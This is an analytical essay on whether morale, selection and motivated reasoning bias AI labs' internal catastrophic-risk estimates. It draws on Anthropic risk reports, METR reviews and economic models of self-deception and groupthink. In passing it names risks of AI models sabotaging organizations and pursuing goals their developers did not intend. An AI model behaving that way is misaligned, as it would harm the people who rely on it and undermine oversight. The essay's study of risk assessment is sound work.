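# Does team morale bias AI labs' internal risk estimates?

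## The claim and what would count as evidence

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also judge how dangerous those systems are. These judgments range from an employee's private guess at the chance of human extinction to the conclusion of an official document, and most of the people who make them work on the systems or alongside those who do. Some researchers worry that these people are badly placed to judge. Building advanced AI takes years of hard work with no assurance that it will turn out well, and a team may need to believe that it will to keep going. If that belief influences the team's view of the danger, its estimates will be too low even though nobody has lied.

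Here, an internal risk estimate is any judgment of danger by someone inside an AI company. Morale is a team's willingness to keep working hard on a shared goal, including its confidence that the work is worthwhile. A team can have high morale without being cheerful. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Fear can keep a team working hard as well as hope can, as long as the team thinks its work makes disaster less likely.

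### What AI companies estimate

The most formal estimates appear in published risk reports. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rates four dangers in words. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models inside organizations that rely on them, and of AI being used to make known chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk of research so automated that it upsets the balance of power as "very low", and of AI being used to make novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its verdict on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) on eight claims, most with their own grade, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Every grade is a judgment call, so a slight bias could enter at many points.

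Companies also decide whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold, a capability level at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or fuller analysis. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year brings roughly an 81-fold gain. In August the company decided that its models had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's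 Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, accepts that the risk was low but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Staff surveys inform these decisions. For the February report, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether its newest model, with better tooling, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. The question was about capability, and Anthropic inferred low danger from low capability.

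*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting his personal odds of a civilization-wide disaster, of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong", at 10–25%. This does not contradict his company's "very low", because he was speaking of the whole course of AI and the report covers models that exist now. The morale argument applies most strongly to the estimate for current models, because that is the one that could stop the team's work.

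### The argument in four links

The claim that morale lowers these estimates breaks into four claims:

1. Long, uncertain work needs optimism, and a team without it slows down or falls apart.
2. That optimism spreads from the chance of success to the size of the danger.
3. It lowers the estimates that staff make.
4. The lowered estimates survive into the official ones.

All four steps have to hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. They are probably not independent, so the figure only illustrates that a plausible story with four steps can still be more likely false than true.

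The need for optimism is clearest in the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time or cost of their own task even though they know that similar tasks overran. For example, a researcher who has seen six projects finish late might still promise the seventh by spring. She is taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of her own project. If she had taken the outside view and forecast from the record of similar projects, she might well have decided not to start.

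*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), borrowing from earlier psychology, defines optimism bias as a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones. The argument about AI companies needs both tendencies to occur together, and they may not. An engineer can be sure that a bridge will open on time and still worry that its welds will fail. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of studies of programmers' judgment, found that most work on optimism bias in that field concerns estimates of effort, which is evidence about how people predict success and has little bearing on how they judge danger.

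Motivated reasoning would lower staff estimates of risk. It means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing, and it doesn't require bad arguments. Suppose a lab tests 100 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and the test is wrong about one in five dangerous models and one in five safe ones. It raises 50 alarms, 40 of them correct. Staff dislike the alarms, so they rerun the test on only those models and drop any alarm that does not recur. If the errors are independent, 34 alarms are left for 50 dangerous models. Each recheck is sensible, but the result is skewed because staff never recheck the models that passed.

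Something similar happened in Anthropic's February survey. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers that implied a more capable model, and the company went back to those five to clarify. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the follow-up as a minor issue and gives no reason to suspect strong pressure, but this is the pattern to look for.

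An organization has its best chance to catch the error when individual estimates become official ones. A reviewer who does not share the author's hopes will push back. Combining the estimates of 16 people also helps, because their random errors mostly cancel. But errors that all 16 share do not cancel, and members of a good team share confidence in the mission. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), about government bodies that assess the danger of their own experiments, cites research that found no clear-cut difference in how strongly cognitive biases affect individuals and groups. The paper considers it just as plausible that groups make the biases worse.

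### Critch's draft and the word "structural"

In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted an early version of the argument in an overview of cognitive biases for a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. A prospective co-author asked him to take the overview out, saying that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science, and Critch released it only years later. He imagined developers with a system too powerful for anyone to stop. He argued that without a mature science of such systems, they would rely on intuition to interpret their experimental results, and that intuition has known faults. He included only effects that had replicated well.

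Critch listed optimism bias, the tendency of people to think themselves less likely than their peers to get cancer or crash a car. Developers might likewise think their own system safer than a rival's, or unable to hurt them personally. Another bias was the mere exposure effect, in which repeated contact with a thing makes people like it more. The effect held up across 208 experiments, and developers spend every day with their system. Critch also listed escalating commitment, or putting more into a failing course of action, to which software teams seem especially prone. A team whose system proved powerful but hard to align might keep the same design when it should switch to a safer one.

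The experiments behind this list measured liking, personal misfortune and persistence with failing projects. None measured how safe a developer judges a machine to be, so Critch is extrapolating when he applies the results to those judgments. He describes these biases as ones developers happen to have, and does not make the morale argument that a company needs them.

That further claim makes the argument structural, meaning that the skew comes from how the organization works and not from individual failings. If every employee were replaced with someone equally able and careful, and the low estimates returned within a couple of years, the cause would be structural. *The Influence of Cognitive Biases on Architectural Technical Debt* (2023), an interview study of people in software teams, describes two ways this can happen. In very casual organizations, often startups, individuals make key decisions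 alone and nobody challenges them. In authoritarian ones, junior staff have too little voice to correct their superiors. The distinction matters for the remedy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an ideal lab whose executives "would not be optimistic by nature", which depends partly on having different people. If the morale argument is right, such executives would have trouble holding a team together, and the fix would have to be a change in who checks the estimates.

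### Optimism can raise an estimate of danger

Optimism can raise or lower a team's risk estimate, depending on whether confidence in its model's progress raises the estimate more than confidence in its safeguards lowers it. One can estimate the danger by multiplying the chance that a model can do great harm by the chance that safeguards fail if it can. A sober observer might put these at 20% and 30%, for a danger of 6%. An enthusiastic team thinks its model is further along and its safeguards are better. If it estimates 40% and 10%, the danger is 4%, lower than the observer's figure. If it estimates 40% and 20%, the danger is 8%, which is higher.

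Confidence in progress appears to be high. In the February survey, staff estimates of their own productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, though METR doubts that people are well calibrated on such questions. Anthropic makes a similar concession in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day but calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

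Insiders can also turn out to be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that people with inside information had been warning loudly about the speed of progress while METR's team expected no substantial acceleration. METR then looked at Anthropic's internal data and found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of 2024 and most of 2025, which bore out the insiders' warnings.

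### Rival explanations

Suppose an internal estimate really is too low. Morale is one possible cause, and at least three others would produce the same number.

A selection effect skews a group's beliefs through who joins and who leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, people who expect AI to kill everyone may not apply to work at AI labs. Such effects can be large. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50%, while the median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to different wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

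Strategic misrepresentation is knowingly giving a favourable forecast because one benefits from it. Anthropic has a motive to do this, since it is now a public company worth about $1 trillion. Ordinary error has no motive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. People can overlook a risk because they haven't encountered the arguments for it, whatever their team's morale.

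The four causes come apart when circumstances change.

| Cause of the low estimate | After someone leaves the company | When pay depends on accuracy | Private and public estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morale | The estimate drifts up | It improves a little, since people do not notice the lean | Match |
| Selection effect | No change; it was low before they joined | No change | Match |
| Strategic misrepresentation | They state the higher figure they held all along | The public figure rises at once | Private is higher |
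| Ordinary error | No change unless they learn something new | Extra care may help, in either direction | Match |

Departures are poor evidence of morale bias without more data. People often leave because their estimate of the risk has risen, so a worried former employee does not prove that leaving cured a bias. A fair test would record the same person's estimate before and after leaving, and would use departures that had nothing to do with risk. The public cases also fit the morale explanation badly. When a researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", key colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Those colleagues held the same view without leaving, so leaving does not explain it. However, the people who speak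 up are a small, self-selected group.

Comparing private with public estimates is more promising, because only misrepresentation predicts a gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. It also judged the central estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. That sentence expressed less doubt than its writers had, but this can happen when a document is shortened for publication, without any intent to mislead.

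### Why nobody can test the claim directly

To show that an estimate is biased, one needs the right answer to compare it with. One can check a weather forecaster by collecting the days on which she gave a 30% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 30% of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave no one to check the forecast. Years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence. If one person puts the yearly risk at 1% and another puts it at 5%, ten years without a catastrophe favour the first estimate by a factor of only about 1.5.

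Other people's opinions cannot establish the true risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates from effectively zero to near certainty and acknowledges that no "objective" probability is available. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that leaders of AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10–25%. The leaders' figures are higher, though the questions are only loosely comparable. That counts against a crude version of the morale argument, but the leaders' figures could still be too low, for example if the true risk is 60%.

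The usable evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it is analogy with organizations whose forecasts were eventually tested against outcomes, such as space agencies and builders of large projects. The rest concerns nearer-term claims about AI that can be checked, such as whether a model has reached a given capability or how fast progress is. Disputes over such claims can be narrow. In early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of the company, concluded from that study that Anthropic had already met the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

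The cleanest test would compare the risk estimates of insiders and outsiders who have the same evidence, so that they differ mainly in whose team they belong to. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Even then, the evidence may not settle much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Also, bias on a checkable question would be evidence of bias in estimates of catastrophic risk only if the same habits of mind produce both, and no one has shown that they do.

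## How morale and hiring could lower risk estimates without dishonesty

Several economists have modeled how a group of honest people could settle on estimates that are too low. In some of their models, people benefit from hope, for example because it comforts them or keeps them working. In others, nobody wants any particular answer, and the low estimates come from how people choose their projects and employers. The economists had investors, lawyers and banks in mind, so applying their models to AI labs is an extrapolation.

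### Why a little optimism can pay

People look forward to good things and dread bad ones, so someone who expects a happy future is happier now. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) therefore define the best belief as the one that gives a person the highest average well-being over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the eventual results. Economists usually assume that accurate beliefs serve people best because they lead to the best decisions, but Brunnermeier and Parker point out that this holds only if beliefs affect people only through their decisions.

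An investor who slightly overrates a stock enjoys the prospect of getting rich and buys a little too much of it. The extra purchase does her almost no harm, because a small departure from the best decision loses very little. Her pleasure, however, grows in proportion to her optimism, so slight optimism usually leaves her better off than an accurate belief would.

A simplified case shows how this could work for danger. It is an illustration and much cruder than Brunnermeier and Parker's own mathematics. Suppose the true risk is p, a person believes it is b, and the belief is worth k(p − b) − (p − b)² to her. The first term is the comfort of believing in a lower risk, and k measures how much she values that comfort. The second term is the cost of acting on a wrong number. The total is highest when b = p − k/2. If the true risk is 10% and k is 0.08, her best belief is 6%. In units of one ten-thousandth,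 the sums are:

| Belief about a 10% risk | Comfort | Cost of error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 6% | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 2% | 64 | 64 | 0 |

If mistakes hurt her four times as much, the best belief rises to 9%. Brunnermeier and Parker likewise expect less bias where errors do more harm, and they note that weather forecasters and people who set gambling odds predict very accurately. Only harm to the believer herself counts here. An engineer who answers a staff survey has little influence on whether her company releases a model, so an error in her answer does her almost no harm, even if the company's error could do everyone great harm. By this reasoning, bias should be worst where each person's answer has the least influence on the decision.

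Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process as unconscious, so the person does not know that her belief is slanted and cannot work back to the true figure.

The model can also produce pessimists. In one example, an asset has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors believe the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Both groups are too hopeful about their own bets. This matters for AI companies because not everyone there has bet on the technology being safe. A safety researcher has staked her career on the danger being real, so she might find a high risk estimate more satisfying than a low one.

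### Confidence as a source of effort

Hope can also be useful because it gets people to work. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, start from the fact that people put off worthwhile tasks because they give immediate effort more weight than distant rewards. Suppose a task takes effort worth 30 and brings a reward worth 100 if it succeeds. A week ahead, a researcher would want to do it if the chance of success were above 30%. On the day, she counts the future reward at only 60% of its value, so she starts only if she thinks the chance is above 50%.

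If the true chance is 40% and she knows it, she doesn't start, and she misses an average gain of 10. If she believes the chance is 55%, she starts and gains 10 on average. But if the true chance is 20% and she believes it is 55%, she also starts, and loses 10 on average. Overconfidence helps her when the true chance is between 30% and 50%, and harms her when it is below 30%. The next section covers experiments and field studies on whether real teams do better work when they are optimistic.

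Bénabou and Tirole's example is a researcher who is unsure of her ability, but they note that the argument works for any uncertainty about the long-term return on effort. If a project might end in disaster, a researcher who needs motivation could therefore be drawn to a lower estimate of the danger, because it makes the work look more worthwhile. For a team that exists to prevent disaster, the effect can be the opposite, because the reward for success grows with the danger. At Anthropic, which was founded out of fear of AI, this might push staff estimates up. Bénabou and Tirole describe a related reversal in which people whose confidence tempts them to work less may play down their past successes to keep themselves working.

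Bénabou and Tirole explain these useful beliefs by supposing that people can partly control what they remember, by dwelling on praise, avoiding reminders of failure and finding reasons to dismiss critics. But people also know, at least to some extent, that their memory is selective, which limits how far a group can fool itself. Suppose that 70 of 100 researchers have a 20% chance of success and have received bad news about it, while the other 30 have a 60% chance and no bad news. If 63 of the 70 forget the bad news, 93 people remember nothing discouraging. Each of them knows how common forgetting is and concludes that her chance is about 33%. So 63 people overestimate their chances by 13 points, 30 underestimate theirs by 27 points, and the average error across the group is zero.

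In the morale argument, the average estimate is wrong only if people do not fully see through their own selective memory. Bénabou and Tirole think this is realistic, though they consider complete naivety even less plausible than complete self-awareness.

Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, suppose that confidence itself makes success more likely, without assuming a weak will. Their example is a lawyer who is less persuasive when he is anxious. He bases his confidence on his record as he remembers it, but he dismisses some of his defeats as flukes and forgets them. A little of this forgetting always leaves him better off in the long run, because he performs better in every case he takes. He also takes a few cases he should have declined, but most of them are only slightly worse than the ones worth taking.

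Compte and Postlewaite add that large increases in confidence can be very harmful. Suppose the lawyer wins 30% of his cases with no confidence and 50% with complete confidence, and that the cost of taking a case is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the full value of a win.

| Share of defeats he forgets | Win rate he believes in | True win rate | Long-run payoff compared with honesty |
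|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% | – |
| One in five | 44% | 39% | about 5% higher |
| Three in five | 65% | 43% | about 3% lower |

A lawyer who forgets most of his defeats wins more often than one who remembers them accurately, but he takes so many bad cases that he ends up worse off.

This model applies only partly to estimates of danger. The lawyer's confidence changes the outcome because it changes how he performs. An engineer's confidence might help her build a better safeguard, but it doesn't change an AI model that is already finished. Compte and Postlewaite's account of when people can fool themselves still applies. Self-deception is easier when results are ambiguous, and easier in teams, where each member can blame the others for a failure. Estimates of catastrophic risk meet both conditions, because many people contribute to them and there is no outcome to check them against.

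### When denial spreads through a team

The self-deception described so far is individual. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when one member's denial makes denial more attractive to the rest of the group. He deliberately leaves out pressure to conform and learning from others, so everyone sees the same news and no one has private information.

Each member of a team decides whether to press on with a project or stop. Pressing on takes effort that costs her c. At the end she receives

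θ × [α × (her own effort) + (1 − α) × (the average effort of the others)],

where effort is 1 if a person presses on and 0 if she stops. The number θ is the value of the project. It is θH if the news about the project is good, which happens with probability q, and θL if the news is bad. The number α is the share of her outcome that depends on her own choice. While she waits for the result, she also feels hope or dread equal to s times what she expects to receive. When bad news comes, she can accept it or put it out of her mind.

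Whether denial spreads between team members depends on the sign of θL, the value of pressing on after bad news. If θL is negative, pressing on does harm. A member who sees her colleagues ignore the bad news knows they will hurt her as well as themselves, which makes the truth more painful and gives her a stronger reason to deny it too. If θL is positive, the project is still worth something after bad news, and colleagues who wrongly press on benefit her. Their mistake makes the bad news less bad for her, so she has less reason to deny it.

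To put numbers on the harmful case, take five colleagues with equal shares in the outcome, so that α is 0.2. Let θH be 10, θL be −10, q be 80%, c be 1 and s be 0.25. Looking away costs nothing in itself, and nobody discounts the future. After bad news, a member's total payoff depends on what she and her colleagues do:

| | She accepts the bad news | She puts it out of her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it and stop | 0 | −1.1 |
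| Colleagues deny it and press on | −10 | −9.5 |

If her colleagues stop, the project is over and the truth does her no harm, so she accepts it. If they press on and she accepts the news, she faces a loss of 8 plus 2 points of dread from knowing it is coming. If she joins them in denial, her eventual loss rises to 10 and denial takes 1 point of effort, but being 80% sure that all is well gives her hope worth 1.5. Denial is then slightly better for her than honesty, with a total loss of 9.5 instead of 10. The same five people with the same evidence could therefore all face the danger or all ignore it.

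A team can settle into either pattern only if it meets a further condition, which Bénabou writes as

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to believe good news, and the right side is the harm that deluded colleagues do to a member. Here they are 4 and 8, so the condition holds. Even then, both patterns can last only if people care about hope to a moderate degree, which in this example means s is between about 0.21 and 0.30. Below that range everyone accepts the news, and above it everyone denies it.

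If θL is 2 instead of −10, the effect reverses, and a person gains less from denial when colleagues also deny the news (1.1) than when they accept it (1.4). Bénabou calls this case group morale and the harmful one groupthink. In the morale case, denial can benefit the whole team, because people who ignore discouraging news do useful work that they would otherwise skip. In the groupthink case, denial lowers each of the five colleagues' payoffs by 2.7, averaged over good and bad times. Some of that loss comes in good times, because a team that buries bad news can never be sure that good news is real, so its members enjoy it less.

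An AI company could be in either case, depending on the kind of bad news. If staff learn that a new model is weaker than they had hoped, carrying on is still useful, so under Bénabou's theory optimism should not spread from one person to another. If they learn that the model is dangerous, carrying on could hurt all of them, and denial can spread. Bénabou expects collective delusion most in ventures that combine new, complex technology and a good chance of profit with a small chance of disaster, and among people who cannot easily escape the outcome. AI staff can change jobs more easily than most people, but a global catastrophe would reach them wherever they worked. It would also reach outsiders, so this part of the theory does not explain why insiders in particular would be in denial. Their shares in the company and their reputations might explain it, since these tie them more closely to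 its success.

Bénabou also shows that denial tends to spread from managers to workers. A manager's bad decision can put workers out of a job, while a worker's misplaced effort does the manager little harm. If the imbalance is large enough, a manager who denies bad news will have workers who deny it too, while the workers have almost no effect on the manager. If this happens in AI companies, a survey of 16 employees gives far fewer than 16 independent opinions.

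The theory also complicates the morale argument, because team members who know their own habits of denial cannot be too optimistic on average. In the example, the true chance of bad news is 20%, and members of the team in denial put it at 20% whatever they are told. Their estimate is far too low when the news is bad and too high when it is good, so it is right on average. The sign of denial is that their estimate does not change with the evidence. A company whose risk estimate stays the same through both alarming and reassuring test results might be in denial even if the estimate looks reasonable. If members are less aware of their habits, their average estimate of danger falls, as it does for Brunnermeier and Parker's investors.

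Bénabou uses the theory to explain why organizations protect dissenters in advance and then refuse to listen to them. Once a team has committed to a project, a colleague who raises bad news only spoils everyone's mood, and if people value hope enough, they would all rather not hear her. Before the news arrives, the same people would vote to protect her, because they know that denial will harm them more than it comforts them.

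Bénabou cites the housing bubble that led to the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that people in such groups believe what they say. Managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities were more likely than lawyers and financial analysts outside the business to buy a house at the peak, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. People who were merely lying to customers would not have risked their own savings. But this evidence does not show that working in the business made them optimistic, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take the job.

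### Low estimates without any wish for them

Overoptimism can also arise in people who gain nothing from being hopeful. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers people who start from different beliefs and choose the action they think most likely to succeed. Each person overrates some actions and underrates others. Overrating an action makes a person more likely to choose it, so people tend to be too optimistic about the actions they choose.

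Suppose a safety team has five possible safeguards, each of which truly has a 70% chance of working. The team's estimates are careful and honest but typically off by about 10 points in either direction. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be about 82%. The team adopts that safeguard and reports an 18% chance of failure when the truth is 30%. The five estimates were right on average, and the error comes from choosing the safeguard with the highest estimate and then reporting that estimate without adjusting it. The same thing can happen when funders choose among rival projects, and the record of large construction projects offers a way to check for it.

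In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), Van den Steen uses a similar mechanism to explain why people credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, and why every member of a group might think herself the best. Similarly, AI companies that each chose the approach to safety they thought best would tend to consider their rivals more dangerous. Critch predicted the same pattern from optimism bias, but because it could also arise this way, finding it would not show that anyone was biased in his sense.

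This explanation suggests a simple remedy, which is to have someone who had no part in choosing the safeguard estimate its chance of failure from fresh tests. Her errors will be unrelated to the team's reasons for choosing it. Raising or lowering the team's morale would make no difference.

Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, finds that learning from experience can leave some of these errors in place. In his model, people work harder when they are confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they unlearn overconfidence faster than underconfidence, and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident. So models in which people have no motive for bias do not all predict low estimates of danger, and the direction of the error can depend on what people believe about their own work.

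### Who joins the company

Hiring can lower a company's risk estimates even if every employee judges honestly. Van den Steen (2010) shows in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* how firms develop shared beliefs, often without intending to. Managers hire people who see things as they do, applicants choose firms whose views they share, and managers direct what their staff learn together. The people who matter most to the firm tend to share these beliefs most strongly. The beliefs grow stronger when the firm is older or more successful, when its manager has firm convictions, and when staff are trusted with big decisions. They can last despite turnover because newcomers are selected in the same way.

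Van den Steen adds that strong culture and good performance may be linked because success produces shared beliefs. The fact that an AI company is both confident and successful is therefore weak evidence that its confidence caused its success.

To see how strong selection can be, suppose many people honestly estimate a risk whose true value is 10%, but their estimates vary. The variation is easiest to describe in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal amounts and never push a probability below zero or above one. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. Let the estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around that value with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 4% and 23%.

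If only the less worried half of these people join AI companies, the average log-odds among staff falls to about −3.0, which corresponds to a risk of 4.8%. If only the more worried half join, the average rises to about −1.4, which corresponds to a risk of 20%, about four times as high.

Real selection is probably weaker than this. If 70% of staff come from the less worried half and 30% from the more worried half, the average corresponds to 7.5%. The direction of selection is also uncertain, because a company that presents itself as the careful alternative may attract people who are unusually afraid of AI. The best evidence on which kind of people apply is what staff say about their own views.

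Asking more staff does not help. Suppose a company surveys 16 staff who all come from the less worried half. Their average answer would usually correspond to a risk between 4.1% and 5.5%. The narrow range makes the estimate look reliable, but every plausible result is about half the true risk. A company could do better by asking people who turned down its job offers or never applied.

Selection also affects companies. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises in groups where any single member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants what is best for all and makes their own estimate of whether the action would do good. Because one member is enough to act, the most optimistic member effectively decides, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

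Suppose ten companies could each release a system with a true risk of 10%, and each would do so only if it estimated the risk at below 3%. If their estimates vary as much as those in the hiring example, each company has about a 10% chance of releasing its system. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company does so is about 65%. The companies that release their systems will typically have sincere risk estimates of about 2%, which are too low by a factor of five.

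In practice companies share much of their evidence and many of their assumptions, so their errors overlap and the chance that at least one goes ahead is lower than 65%. The curse reverses when a single objector can stop an action. If any of five reviewers can block a release, the most worried one decides, and the company will err towards caution. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people who could act alone should consider what the rest of the group would decide.

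The curse alone does not fit what leaders of AI companies say. If companies built AI because their risk estimates were the lowest, their leaders would give unusually low figures, but some have mentioned 10–25%, which is not low. They may be going ahead for another reason, such as a belief that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Someone who believes this can go ahead even if she thinks the risk is high and is not optimistic about AI in general, though she does need to be optimistic about her own company.

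### How large the effects are

These models show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is in a real lab. In the first example, the result depends on k, the value of comfort. With a true risk of 10%, the best belief is 9% if k is 0.02, 6% if k is 0.08, and 2% if k is 0.16. For AI researchers, nobody has measured k, s (the weight that Bénabou's team members give to hope), or the share of failures that people forget.

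Readers also can't tell from a low estimate which model produced it. An average estimate of 6% when the true risk is 10% could come from staff who value comfort at k = 0.08, or equally from staff who take no comfort in their beliefs, if about 85% of them belonged to the less worried half before they were hired. Independent reviewers would correct both errors, but protecting dissenters would do little about the second, since nobody in that company is keeping quiet.

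Bénabou wrote that no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market existed yet, and he relied on case studies and official investigations of disasters. He suggests estimating how much people value hope by seeing what they would pay for arrangements that force them to face bad news, or that spare them from it. AI companies that let in outside evaluators are in a sense choosing to face bad news. But they may also want to satisfy regulators and customers, so what they spend on these evaluations is weak evidence of how much their staff value hope.

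## Whether long, uncertain work needs optimism

The morale argument begins with the claim that people cannot keep up long, uncertain work without optimism. The word covers several different attitudes. An optimistic engineer might:

1. enjoy the work;
2. believe that her effort makes a difference;
3. expect the project to succeed;
4. believe that the danger is small.

She can hold some of these attitudes without the others. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of success whatever she does, and another has a 5% chance without her and an 8% chance with her. She should expect the first project to succeed, but her effort affects only the second. Only the last of the four attitudes is a judgment of danger. If enjoyment or a sense that their effort counts can keep people going, a company can have high morale and still estimate its risks accurately.

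### What people think one ought to believe

Most people think optimism is useful. Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008), in *Prescribed Optimism*, had 383 participants imagine someone facing an investment, an award application, an operation or a dinner party. A third of them said which prediction would be best for that person to make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). Their answers averaged 1.12, which is 0.93 standard deviations above accuracy. The others said what the person, or they themselves, would actually predict, and both groups averaged 0.82. Participants thus expected people to be overly optimistic and thought they should be even more so. Across all three groups, answers averaged 1.24 when the person had already committed to a course of action and 0.61 when the person had not yet committed.

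In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) told 80 people the true chance of success in similar stories, between 65% and 75%, and asked what the main character should believe it to be. When she needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended a figure about 8 points too high. When she had to make important decisions based on the figure, they recommended one less than 2 points too high, which was statistically indistinguishable from the true chance.

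A company uses a risk report to make decisions, so by this standard the engineers who write it should be accurate. But the same engineers may then have to work hard on the model they have just assessed. Nobody in these experiments had to hold an accurate belief for one purpose and a hopeful one for another.

People may want even a motivated person to estimate the odds accurately. Miller et al. (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, gave three of the 2008 stories to 331 students. Half answered the original question and leaned towards optimism, averaging 0.37 on a scale from −2 to +2. The other half said whether the character should overestimate or underestimate her chances, and leaned towards underestimating (−0.23). In two further studies, students recommended feeling and thinking optimistically but not overestimating the odds. However, the characters in these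 stories had little or no further control over the outcome, so overestimating their chances could not have made them work harder.

People can prefer pessimism to optimism when the outcome is a danger. In *Do people desire optimism from others during a novel global crisis?*, Miller, Strueder and colleagues found that participants generally wanted others to overestimate the likelihood of the bad outcomes that worried participants most, often because this would encourage people to protect themselves. Participants preferred more accurate estimates for good outcomes.

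### Whether optimism improves performance

Tenney and colleagues also tested whether optimism helps. After a short practice test, the researchers told a random half of the participants that they would do well on the real test and the other half that they would do badly, regardless of their practice scores. In a test of guessing people's ages from photographs, those told they would do well expected to get 66% right, while the others expected 44%. A separate set of participants predicted how much difference this optimism would make.

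| Task | Told they would do well | Told they would do badly | Gap that others predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages (102 people) | 42.7% correct | 39.4% correct | 14 points |
| Maths test (203 people) | 45.3% correct | 44.0% correct | 12 points |
| Finding Waldo in crowded pictures (310 people) | 5.6 of 12 found | 5.3 of 12 found | 2.1 pictures |
| Time spent on the Waldo pictures | 15.0 minutes | 12.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

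The hopeful group searched about 21% longer, a statistically significant difference (d = 0.31), and found about 5% more Waldos, which was not significant. In another run of the maths test, the people with low expectations scored higher, 45% against 38%, probably because they happened to be slightly better at maths. The predictors greatly overestimated how much optimism would raise scores and underestimated how much it would lengthen the search. A manager who works to keep a team hopeful might make the same mistakes.

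These results do not rule out that optimism improves performance. For the Waldo pictures, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about a third of a standard deviation. The tasks also paid little, and a quarter of an hour of puzzles is weak evidence of whether someone will stay with a research project for five years. Extra persistence could matter much more over five years, or it could keep someone working on a design that does not work. Telling people that they are good at a task also raises both their expectation of success and their belief that effort will pay off, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two beliefs.

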